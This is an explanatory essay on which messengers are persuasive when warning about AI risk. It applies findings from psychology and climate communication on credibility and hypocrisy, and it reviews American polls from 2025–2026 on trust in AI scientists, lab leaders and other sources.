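# Who should warn about AI risk: what research on climate messengers implies

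## How the effect of a messenger is measured

Many people who build artificial intelligence, and many who don't, warn that it could do grave harm. The most serious warnings concern existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Almost nobody who hears such a warning can check it, because the arguments are technical and the event, if it ever comes, lies in the future. Listeners therefore judge whether the speaker knows the subject and would speak honestly about it. Psychologists began to measure that judgement in the middle of the twentieth century. Climate researchers later borrowed their methods because the public also had to rely partly on someone's word about a large and slow danger.

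A messenger is the person or body an audience believes a warning comes from. By late 2026, the messengers on AI included lab leaders (the heads of the companies that build and sell the most capable models), employees who had resigned from the labs, and some of the field's most decorated scientists, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. People outside the field also warned about AI, including Pope Leo XIV and other clergy, some American conservatives, activists, authors, and online creators paid to do so. AI ethicists warn too, but mostly about harms they already see, such as discrimination and surveillance, and some regard talk of extinction as a distraction.

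Climate researchers have asked whether a scientist's standing as an expert changes what an audience believes, and whether conservatives or churchgoers listen more readily to an in-group messenger, someone who shares their party, faith or other identity. They have also asked whether audiences discount a hypocrite, such as a climate scientist who flies a great deal, and whether it helps to tell people how many experts agree. These questions apply to this company too. A lab leader who warns about AI looks at least superficially like the climate scientist who flies a great deal. The question about expert agreement transfers least well, since AI researchers disagree about extinction far more than climate scientists disagree about the cause of global warming.

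### Credibility and its two parts

Source credibility is how far an audience thinks a messenger knows the truth (expertise) and will tell it (trustworthiness). A social psychology textbook from Macmillan defines the term by the same pair. Both are perceptions, so a real expert whom nobody recognises as one has no credibility in this sense. A messenger can easily have one without the other, as when a car dealer knows a car well but has a reason to overpraise it, or an honest friend knows nothing about cars. *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) reports five experiments on a similar case, in which people priced used cars from the estimates of advisers who differed in mechanical skill and who were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller, or neutral.

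*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the founding experiment. Yale history students read a booklet of four short articles on current issues, each with an author or periodical named at the end. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students were told it was by Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and others were told the same article came from Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper. In an apparently unrelated opinion survey five days earlier, 94% of the class had called Oppenheimer trustworthy and about 1% had said the same of Pravda.

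Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student moved towards an article's position and subtracted those in which a student moved away. The net figure was 23.0% under trusted names and 6.6% under distrusted names. The students did about equally well on a factual quiz whichever name they had seen (84% of answers correct against 82%), so they understood articles attributed to distrusted sources such as Pravda but were less likely to accept what they took the articles to be arguing.

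Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, leaving net changes of roughly 12% and 14%. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people remember an argument but stop connecting it with the person who made it. They expected an exception when a communicator is so closely tied to a position that anyone who thinks of the issue also thinks of the communicator. This may well be true of some of the best-known voices on AI risk, and if so, those who are distrusted would stay at a disadvantage.

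The evidence is limited by later standards, because only 61 students attended all three sessions, and all of them were taking the same advanced course at one university.

### Why an unexpected warning persuades

Trustworthiness depends partly on what a messenger stands to gain. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams found in 1966 that a speaker of low prestige could persuade people by arguing against self-interest. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* reports that, in their study, a criminal who called for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. A warning against self-interest works the same way. The messenger loses money, position or allies by giving it, so listeners have fewer ulterior motives to suspect.

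Eagly, Wood and Chaiken worked out the reasoning behind this in 1978. Wood (1978) describes their study in a master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech on the environmental side. The researchers varied whether participants were told that he had past ties to industry or to environmental groups, and whether his listeners were company workers or a crowd of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

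Readers had reason to suspect the lawyer with the environmental past of a knowledge bias, meaning that his history had skewed his view of the facts. They thought he was sincere, but he persuaded them less than a man with industrial ties who gave the same speech. They had reason to suspect the lawyer who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear of a reporting bias, meaning that he might know better and be unwilling to say so. Readers thought he was insincere, and his speech did little to persuade them.

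A listener who thinks an AI lab leader exaggerates danger to make a product sound powerful suspects a reporting bias. A listener who thinks an activist has spent ten years among people who all believe the same thing suspects a knowledge bias, and a show of sincerity won't help because the listener already thinks the activist is sincere. *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* (Wallace, Wegener and Petty, 2020) set out to show that audiences perceive bias and untrustworthiness separately, and suggested that some earlier researchers had conflated them.

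Wood lists nine earlier studies in which speakers who took unexpected positions generally seemed more honest and more expert, and persuaded more. She also names two in which the predicted pattern did not fully appear. For her own experiment, she predicted that when a position is very far from what listeners already think, they may not believe that the facts led anyone to it, and may attribute it to bias, whoever is speaking. She tested this on students' views about pornography on campus. If the prediction holds more widely, a warning of extinction would gain less from a surprising messenger than a milder warning would.

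### What a warning is worth: an illustration

Arithmetic makes the logic of interest easier to see. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a serious danger is real. A well-informed messenger with nothing to gain would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100 and absent in 900, so the messenger would give 80 correct warnings and 180 false alarms. Since 80 of the 260 warnings are correct, a listener who hears one should now put the chance that the danger is real at about 31%.

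A second messenger gains from warning, and would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.75 if it were not. In 1,000 cases, he gives 90 correct warnings and 675 false alarms, so his warning raises the listener's estimate from 10% to only about 12%. He is more likely than the first messenger to warn of a real danger, but his warning changes the estimate less because he would probably have given it even if there were no danger.

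The strength of a warning as evidence is the ratio between the probability that the messenger would give it if the danger were real and the probability that they would give it if it were not. That ratio is 4 for the disinterested messenger and 1.2 for the interested one. Someone who loses by warning might do it with probability 0.4 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not, a ratio of 8, and a listener who hears that warning should raise their estimate of the danger to about 47%. Such a messenger stays silent in most cases where the danger is real, so their rare warning is stronger evidence and their silence is less reassuring than one might think.

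Additional messengers add evidence only to the extent that their judgements are independent. Two disinterested messengers who reached the same view separately would raise the listener's estimate to 64%. If the second only repeats the first, the estimate stays at 31%.

This is how a careful listener ought to reason. The students at Yale reasoned roughly this way on the day, but over the next four weeks they became more receptive to Pravda's articles even though nothing about Pravda had changed. People also disagree about which probabilities to assign. For example, they disagree about whether a lab leader gains or loses by warning about AI, and the answer changes the result a lot.

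### A source experiment, step by step

To find out what listeners actually do, researchers run a source experiment. They give randomly chosen groups the same message, attributed to a different messenger in each group, and compare the effects. An experiment with a warning about AI would go roughly like this.

1. The researcher writes one text, perhaps a page on why people might lose control of advanced AI, and words it so that every messenger on the list could plausibly have written it.
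2. A computer assigns each participant to a version at random. One group reads the page under a lab leader's name, another under a bishop's, and another with no name attached. A control group reads no warning at all.
3. Everyone answers the same questions, which cover belief (how likely is the danger?), concern (how much does it worry you?) and policy support (would you back this law?).
4. The researcher checks that participants noticed the name. Hovland and Weiss did this, and between 86% and 93% of answers named the source correctly straight after the reading.
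5. Some weeks later the researcher puts the questions again, without having told anyone to expect it.

Researchers randomly assign each participant a version to read, so the groups, if large enough, start out alike on average in politics, age and everything else. A difference in their answers then comes from the version they read.

Comparing the unnamed text with the control group measures the effect of the text, and comparing the bishop's version with the unnamed one measures the effect of the bishop's name. Comparing the bishop with the lab leader shows only which of them persuades more, not whether either name helped or hurt. Hovland and Weiss had no unnamed version, and they admitted that they could not tell whether Oppenheimer's name had raised agreement or Pravda's had lowered it. Wood included a baseline, a speaker whose background readers knew nothing about. She also cites a 1968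 experiment by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who took the expected position was slightly less credible than such a baseline but just as persuasive. This suggests that a biased messenger is sometimes no less persuasive than an anonymous one.

Belief and policy support are measured separately because a messenger may change one without changing the other. According to the Macmillan textbook, which draws on Goethals and Nelson (1973), people rely on those who resemble them in matters of preference and on those who differ from them in matters of fact, since agreement from someone different is harder to attribute to shared prejudice. How likely AI is to escape control is a question of fact, though an unresolved one, while how much to give up for safety is partly a question of values. By this reasoning, an in-group messenger should increase support for a law more than belief in the danger.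 This is a guess about AI that could be tested with an experiment that varies the messenger.

### Why a poll of trust cannot replace the experiment

Polls are cheaper and far more common than experiments. A pollster lists possible messengers, such as scientists, company heads and religious leaders, and asks how much people trust each to tell the truth about AI. The answers measure stated trust, not who changes people's views. Hovland and Weiss measured both in the same class.

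| Topic | Students calling each source trustworthy | Net opinion change under each name |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic submarines | Oppenheimer 94%, Pravda 1% | 36.0% and 0.0% |
| Steel shortage | Planning bulletin 81%, anti-labour columnist 17% | 22.9% and −3.8% |
| Antihistamines | Medical journal 95%, mass-circulation magazine 6% | 22.6% and 13.3% |
| Future of cinemas | Fortune 89%, film-gossip columnist 21% | 12.9% and 16.7% |

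Stated trust in Fortune was 68 points higher than in the gossip columnist, yet the columnist persuaded slightly more people. With about 30 students under each name, her lead amounts to one student, so it is safest to call the result a tie. Even a tie is evidence against inferring persuasion from trust ratings, although on submarines trust and persuasion went together almost perfectly.

Polls can also mislead because they rate people in general, before anyone has said anything, and so can't measure whether a particular statement is surprising from a particular person. Readers thought the lawyer with the environmental past was honest, so he would have done well on a poll question about honesty, but his speech still persuaded less. A criminal would come last in any poll of trust on law enforcement, but he persuaded people when he argued for more of it.

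*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004), a review of five decades of experiments, found that more credible sources are usually more persuasive, but that under some conditions they are less so. *The persuasive effects of source credibility* (Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt, 1978) identified circumstances in which credibility helped, hurt or made no difference, and pointed to the listener's prior opinion as an important factor. *Highly Credible Sources* (Dholakia and Sternthal, 1977) found that when people inferred their own views from how they had just behaved, the less credible speaker left them with the more favourable attitude. One possible explanation is that people who have gone along with an unimpressive speaker cannot attribute their behaviour to the speaker, so they conclude that the idea must have been a good one.

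Messengers also influence some people more than others. In Chaiken's (1980) experiments, readers with a stake in the issue responded to the number of arguments and were little affected by how likable the communicator was. This result concerns likability, so it applies only loosely to credibility, but it fits a wider pattern in persuasion research, in which a source's credibility has the most effect on people who know little about the subject and have no settled view. A large part of the public may still be in that position on AI. If so, messengers will matter less once people form settled opinions, and experiments run today may overstate the effect the same messengers will have later.

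### What comes along with a real name

Outside the laboratory, different messengers don't deliver the same text. A pope and the head of an AI lab also differ in fame and in how audiences see their politics. If worry about AI rises after the pope speaks but not after the lab head does, any of these differences could be the cause, as could another event that week. A source experiment removes the differences in wording and timing by presenting the same text under different names, but it doesn't separate the effects of what each name conveys. A study that puts Pope Leo's name on a text measures the combined effect of his faith, his office and his familiarity.

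Researchers can invent messengers to get round this problem, but invented people can also differ in several ways at once. The speaker in Wood's experiment was a fictional student called Jim H., and she wanted to vary only his attitude to free speech. But he was a Unitarian who supported abortion rights in the version where he favoured free speech, and a Catholic who was against abortion in the version where he opposed it. A reader who distrusted him in either version may have been reacting to his religion. To learn whether being a scientist helps someone warn about AI, an experimenter has to change only the messenger's profession and keep party, faith and fame the same. That is easy to do with an invented professor, but it can't be done with a real person such as Geoffrey Hinton.

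Using the same text for every messenger has a drawback. Hovland and Weiss deliberately chose sources who could plausibly have taken either side, but a warning that either a bishop or a company head could have signed leaves out whatever makes each of them worth hearing. They also noted that their students were a captive audience. In ordinary life people choose whom to listen to, and a famous messenger reaches millions who would never open a paper by an obscure one. Random assignment removes that advantage, so the messenger who does best in a source experiment may not be the one who changes the most minds in practice.

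## Whom people say they trust on AI

In a poll about AI, "trust" can mean believing that a messenger tells the truth about the technology, or believing that a company will build and use it carefully. Pollsters mostly ask about the second kind of trust, but only the first bears directly on who should warn about AI risk. People who think the head of an AI lab is reckless might rate him poorly on the second and still believe him when he says his product is dangerous.

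Two 2025 studies come closest to measuring the first kind of trust. In one, researchers had Americans rate AI scientists on the same scale as climate scientists. In the other, pollsters asked whose guidance on AI safety people trusted most.

### AI scientists next to climate scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) surveyed a national panel of US adults for *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. They asked 1,538 people about climate scientists in November 2023. They asked about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555 people) and again in February 2025 (1,716 people). Respondents rated each field from 1 to 5 on 13 items, eight of which are in the table. A higher score is always more favourable, so a low score on unintended consequences means people think the field causes them.

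| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.50 | 3.87 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.29 | 3.88 |
| Mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.37 |

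AI scientists had the worst overall score of the three groups, and it did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025. Walter and colleagues attribute this mainly to unintended consequences, the item on which AI scientists scored lowest in both years. Trustworthiness looks at least as important for deciding who should warn. AI scientists trail climate scientists by 0.65 points on trustworthiness, nearly the same as on unintended consequences (0.66), but by only 0.18 on competence. Their largest gap with scientists in general is on trustworthiness (0.59). Americans therefore credit AI scientists with most of the expertise that makes a source credible, but with much less of the trustworthiness.

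The item on unintended consequences is hard to interpret as evidence about messengers. Someone who accepts Geoffrey Hinton's warnings believes that AI research may have terrible consequences nobody intended, and would rate AI scientists low on this item for that reason. A low score therefore partly reflects agreement with the warning, and it would be a mistake to read it as unwillingness to listen. Climate scientists don't have this problem, because their research isn't a significant cause of global warming.

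"AI scientists" is also a broad category. It includes both a university professor who has never worked for a company and a researcher employed by OpenAI, and people may well see the two differently.

The study's clearest contrast is that ratings of climate scientists divide along political lines much more than ratings of AI scientists do. American liberals rated all three groups more favourably than conservatives did, but the gap on the five-point scale was 1.32 points for climate scientists, 0.85 for scientists in general, and only 0.48 for AI scientists in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists and 2% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists in 2025. When Walter and colleagues added the news outlets people follow, the figures rose to 49% and 7%.

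Climate researchers tested in-group messengers on an audience already split by party, where a conservative messenger might reach people who had stopped listening to scientists. In early 2025, the audience for AI warnings was barely split by party, so an in-group messenger had less of a barrier to overcome. This difference affects how well the climate findings apply to AI.

A second survey found a similar pattern. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 2,519 US adults in October 2025. When asked how risky AI would be for society, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the two highest-risk answers out of five. But the parties differed on whether scientists, who might be the ones warning them, keep the public's interests in mind.

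Eom and colleagues also sorted respondents by how far they accept science as a source of knowledge and of guidance for society. Those who accept it least were, if anything, slightly more worried about AI, with 52.9% putting AI in the top two risk categories, compared with 48.4% of those who accept it most. It seems unlikely that they became worried by deferring to scientists, though some may have learned of the risk from scientists without deferring to them.

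The near-equality between parties may not last. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Boston 25 News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

### Whose guidance people would take

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the most direct poll on messengers. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that the sources people trusted most for guidance on AI safety were AI researchers at universities and international bodies. AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists also ranked near the top, while one person in five trusted nobody.

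The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the sponsor's own summary, gives a combined figure of 69% for university AI researchers, non-profit AI researchers and international bodies, so 69% is not the share who trust academics. It also reports that AI companies and their leaders scored significantly lower.

That title shows the sponsor's interest, which readers should allow for. During the survey, respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. In one of them, they read that critics warn of extreme risks and that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. If the trust question came last in the survey, as it does in Bryson Gillette's presentation of the results, respondents had just been thinking about catastrophe and about AI researchers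 as the people who see it coming. This could have raised researchers' ranking. It probably didn't cause company leaders' low ranking, because pollsters with no stake in the matter find the same thing.

Bryson Gillette found that the people most likely to trust nobody on AI were those who had never used it (35%), Republican women (31%), and conservatives and rural residents (29% each). But 30% of people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact also trusted nobody, one and a half times the share among the general public. A fair number of the most worried Americans are therefore not following any messenger they say they trust.

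Bryson Gillette also scored respondents on how well they knew what AI systems could already do. University researchers ranked first or tied for first in every group. But among the 15% who scored lowest, they tied with researchers at non-profits and "AI company executives and engineers". If credibility matters most to people who know least about AI, as it tends to on other subjects, then the people a messenger can influence most also distinguish least between an independent researcher and a company. The low-scoring group contains only about 300 people, so this evidence is only suggestive.

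An answer such as "AI company executives and engineers" also combines two very different kinds of messenger. A chief executive and a junior engineer have different things to lose by speaking, and how people see either one is a poor guide to how they would see an engineer who has resigned in protest.

The respondents got most of their information about AI from social media, traditional news and science communicators. Even a trusted university researcher mostly reaches the public through someone else, and the audience may remember the presenter rather than the researcher.

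### Chief executives

Pollsters have collected far more data on trust in company heads than on trust in anyone else. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, 3% of Americans said they had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% some, 29% not so much, and 45% none at all.

The only poll here on named executives came from CNBC and the Generation Lab in August 2026. It asked, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). All the respondents were Americans between 18 and 34 (Financial Express, *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*), but press reports have sometimes made it sound like a poll of the whole country. *AI has failed to win people's trust* (Lahiri), for example, gives the sample as 1,088 respondents and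 does not mention their ages.

A majority distrusted each of the nine executives on the list. Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir was the most distrusted, at 81%, followed by Palantir's chairman Peter Thiel (79%), Dario Amodei of Anthropic (about 76%) and Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company Alphabet (about 74%). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were all close to 70%. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the least distrusted, at 65%.

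Amodei's place on the list doesn't show that his warnings made people distrust him. He has warned about AI more insistently than most of the others, and distrust of him among young Americans was seven percentage points higher than distrust of Altman. But Pichai, who is not known for alarming people, did almost as badly. Nadella's 65% and 35% add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents couldn't say they had never heard of someone, or that the pollsters left such answers out. If respondents had to choose, many of those who "distrust" Amodei or Pichai may not know who they are. The question was also about responsible conduct, so the answers don't show whether anyone thinks Amodei's warnings are false.

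Polls about the companies give similar results. The Future of Life Institute cites a Pew Research Center study from April 2025 in which 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, 76% thought companies were not open enough about how they use AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

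CBS News (2026) asked about motives, which are closer to what a listener weighs when someone gives a warning. Its May poll gave 2,064 adults a range of reasons why AI companies might be encouraging people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers, while smaller majorities thought they wanted scientific and medical advances. People who see the companies this way have good reason to look for a hidden motive when an executive speaks, including when he warns about danger.

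### Governments, journalists and campaigners

Most Americans also have a low opinion of their government's handling of AI. In the same CBS poll, two-thirds thought government policy certainly or probably would not ensure appropriate use of AI. The Associated Press and NORC found that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and that few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

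Yet people still want the government to act. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. Among the young adults in the CNBC poll, 40% wanted the federal government to set the rules and 36% preferred an independent expert body. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether to develop advanced AI, national regulators ranked near the top, just behind international scientific organisations. People seem to give an institution authority because deciding is its job, whether or not they have much faith in it, so a poll on who should make the rules is a poor guide to who should give the warnings.

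Journalists' trust ratings depend heavily on how the question is worded. Independent technology journalists were among the leading sources of guidance in the Bryson Gillette survey. But in Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), news organisations had a net score of −22, meaning that people who distrusted them outnumbered those who trusted them by 22 points. AI companies scored higher, at −14. Morning Consult had asked whom people trust to *use* AI responsibly, so its ranking has very little to do with warnings. Only respondents themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5) had positive net scores. The two polls don't really conflict, because a reader who distrusts a newspaper that publishes machine-written articles may still trust its reporter to investigate an AI company.

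Direct evidence on trust in activists is hard to find. The closest is the Bryson Gillette survey, in which non-profit AI researchers did well. But respondents may have pictured someone analyzing data at a desk, so the result probably overstates trust in people who protest outside AI labs. The survey's sponsor is also a non-profit.

Nearly all of these polls are American. Lahiri also reports European surveys, in which 84% of EU citizens agreed that AI and robots need careful management and 66% thought AI would destroy more jobs than it creates. Those figures cover opinions of the technology and its regulation, but not whom Europeans would believe about it.

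### Distrusted executives and shared fears

In the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a danger that several of those leaders have described. These results seem puzzling because many people share the leaders' concern without trusting them.

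At least 47% of Americans must both distrust the leaders and worry about human survival. The 74% who distrust the leaders leave 26% who don't or who gave no opinion. Even if all of that 26% were among the worried 73%, the other 47 points would have to come from people who distrust the leaders. This means at least 64% of those who distrust the leaders are also worried about human survival.

The same totals would fit a country in which nearly everyone who distrusts the executives is worried and nobody else is. To find out whether people who trust an executive worry more or less than people who don't, a pollster has to break down the answers to one question by the answers to the other.

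Part of the puzzle disappears because the questions measure different things. Someone who thinks that careless people are building a dangerous machine will both distrust the builders and fear the machine. A Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September 2026, came close to asking about both at once. It found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Many of these people may fear AI partly because they distrust the companies.

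The public's fears also differ somewhat from the executives'. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order in a September poll. Most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried about people misusing it.

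The size of the agreement also depends heavily on wording. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, only 33% thought the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. The Quinnipiac poll was taken only weeks apart from this one, but its 73% and the 33% here can both be right, because people can be concerned about something without thinking it likely, as most are about a house fire. Writers can therefore make the public seem more or less in agreement with the executives by choosing which of the two figures to quote.

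Many people probably also grew uneasy about AI for reasons other than executives' warnings. Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2026, up from 37% in 2021 (Lahiri). Executives began to warn more loudly during those years, but hundreds of millions of people also first used chatbots then, so the rise is weak evidence for the effect of either. By the spring of 2026, more voters had a negative view of AI than a positive one, 46% to 26%, according to an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters (Fortune, 2026).

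Warnings from inside the AI industry were all over the news in September 2026, which makes that month a rough test of their effect on public opinion. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The poll also found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, but its margin of error is 3 points, so the rise may be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The warnings don't seem to have caused a large swing in how people judge AI overall. They could still have raised fears about human survival, which neither question measures.

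A distrusted executive could still have persuaded people. Listeners may have found his warning more convincing if they thought it went against his interest, like the criminal's speech in the 1966 experiment, though the CBS findings on motives suggest that many people would need convincing that it did. Or the sleeper effect may have helped him, as it helped Pravda at Yale.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll doesn't show which of these accounts is right either. In it, 55% thought slowing down AI development, as the companies were calling for, would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad. Some of the 55% may have changed their minds when they heard the companies, some had surely wanted a slowdown for years, and a few may support it despite the companies' support for it.

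Repeated interviews with the same people would help more than another one-off survey. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer of 2026. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. If the pollsters also asked which warnings people had heard, and from whom, they could see whether those who had listened to an executive later changed their views more than those who hadn't. Even then, people who listen to a long interview with the head of an AI lab were probably not typical of the public to begin with.

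## Lab leaders who warn about AI while building it

Lab leaders who warn about AI face the question of why anyone should listen to them when they are building it. Shahzeen Attari, a researcher at Indiana University, faced a milder version after giving a seminar on how people perceive energy use. An audience member asked why anyone should listen to her when she had flown to the meeting. Attari thought her travel had nothing to do with her findings, and she and two colleagues ran experiments to test whether audiences agreed.

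### What a large carbon footprint costs a climate scientist

Attari describes their first study, from 2016, in Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*. Participants imagined a talk by a leading climate researcher, then read one of 18 endings that gave him different personal habits. In one he had a large house, high bills and no efficient appliances, and in another a modest house, low bills and green electricity. Participants found the wasteful researcher much less credible and were less inclined to save energy themselves. They minded his home energy use more than his flying, although flying contributes far more to a researcher's emissions. Inverse's *There Are Two Kinds of Climate Change Hypocrisy That Need to Stop* reports that buying carbon offsets reduced the loss of trust but didn't eliminate it.

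Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, tested whether the damage extends to support for policies. In May 2017 they recruited 3,646 American adults online. Each read about a distinguished researcher who advised people to fly less and use less energy at home, then argued for one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. An audience member asked about the researcher's own home. Half the participants read that he had a modest house and a low energy bill, and the rest that he had a large house and a high bill and hadn't yet switched to green electricity.

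On a scale from −1 to +1, the modest researcher's credibility averaged 0.51 and the wasteful one's 0.07, a difference of 0.44. One of the six statements in the scale was that the researcher's behaviour matched his advice, so some of the difference follows automatically from the story. That statement can't account for all of it, because even if every participant had gone from strongly agreeing with it to strongly disagreeing, the average would have dropped by only 0.33.

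Support for the policies fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the policies and by 0.07 for renewable energy, which could be chance. Attari and colleagues also report that 69 of the 81 participants who found the researcher most credible supported a carbon tax, against 4 of the 34 who found him least credible. But nobody assigned participants to those groups at random, and many of them probably believed him because they already wanted the tax. The 0.2 points are therefore the better estimate of how his electricity bill affected support.

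A separate experiment with 1,772 people tested whether a researcher could regain credibility. Some participants read that he used to waste energy at home but had since installed efficient light bulbs and turned down the thermostat, while others read that he had moved to a smaller house and put solar panels on the roof. Both changes restored his credibility to roughly that of someone who had never been wasteful, as did giving up some or all of his flights. The participants were young, like most online samples of the time. They also answered minutes after reading, so the loss and recovery of credibility may not last.

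### Experts, neighbours and the very virtuous

Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, tested whether a messenger can also be too virtuous. They suspected do-gooder derogation, in which people disparage someone whose conduct makes their own look bad. They analysed answers from 2,204 Americans who read about Katherine Branner, described as either a leading scientist giving a talk or a neighbour on her way home. She recommended a renewable electricity plan that cost about 10% more and described how she lived. In the most virtuous version, she ate no meat or cheese, never flew, and had one of the most efficient homes in the country. In the least virtuous, she ate a lot of meat and hadn't signed up for the plan herself.

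| Branner's lifestyle | Credibility as expert | Credibility as neighbour | Interest in plan, expert | Interest in plan, neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.57 | 2.87 |
| Somewhat sustainable | 0.56 | 0.59 | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| Highly sustainable | 0.57 | 0.56 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

Credibility runs from −1 to +1 and interest from 1 to 5. The most virtuous Branner was no more credible than the moderate one and slightly less persuasive, though the difference in persuasiveness may be due to chance. Living inconsistently reduced interest by 0.51 points when she was presented as an expert and by 0.18 when she was presented as a neighbour. Sparkman and Attari suggest that people hold experts to a higher standard, and lab leaders are much more like experts than neighbours.

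### Why people dislike hypocrites

People seem to dislike hypocrites for more than their inconsistency. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, argue that condemning a bad act leads listeners to believe that the speaker doesn't commit it. Hypocrites therefore gain an undeserved reputation for virtue, and people resent having been fooled.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes their five studies. In the first, 619 participants read about misconduct such as doping or cheating in an exam. They thought better of a character who condemned it, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. Condemning misconduct improved a reputation more than claiming to behave well, and people judged a music pirate who condemned piracy more harshly than one who lied about it. In the fourth study, the most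 relevant here, participants judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act and admitted doing it, no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the last study, confessing to an unrelated misdeed didn't help.

Lab leaders are open about building AI, but the climate results make it doubtful that candour will protect them from the penalty. Attari's researcher admitted his high bills when someone asked, Branner volunteered hers, and both still lost credibility. The findings may differ because Jordan and colleagues asked what people thought of a person, while the climate researchers asked whether to take the person's advice. A listener can forgive Branner for eating meat and still conclude that the problem can't be urgent. Sparkman and Attari raise this possibility.

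Candour may also damage lab leaders' reputations. Huppert and colleagues found that people who admit to a nuanced moral position can be judged more harshly than hypocrites, according to the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). Lab leaders take a nuanced position when they say that AI could be catastrophic and that it is right for them to build it.

### What lab leaders have said and done

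Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in February 2015, months before the lab existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival (Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*). In 2023 he described the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us". In May of that year he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*). By November, Altman was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" didn't mention extinction. Amodei also published a long, hopeful essay in 2024, partly to shed his reputation as a "doomer".

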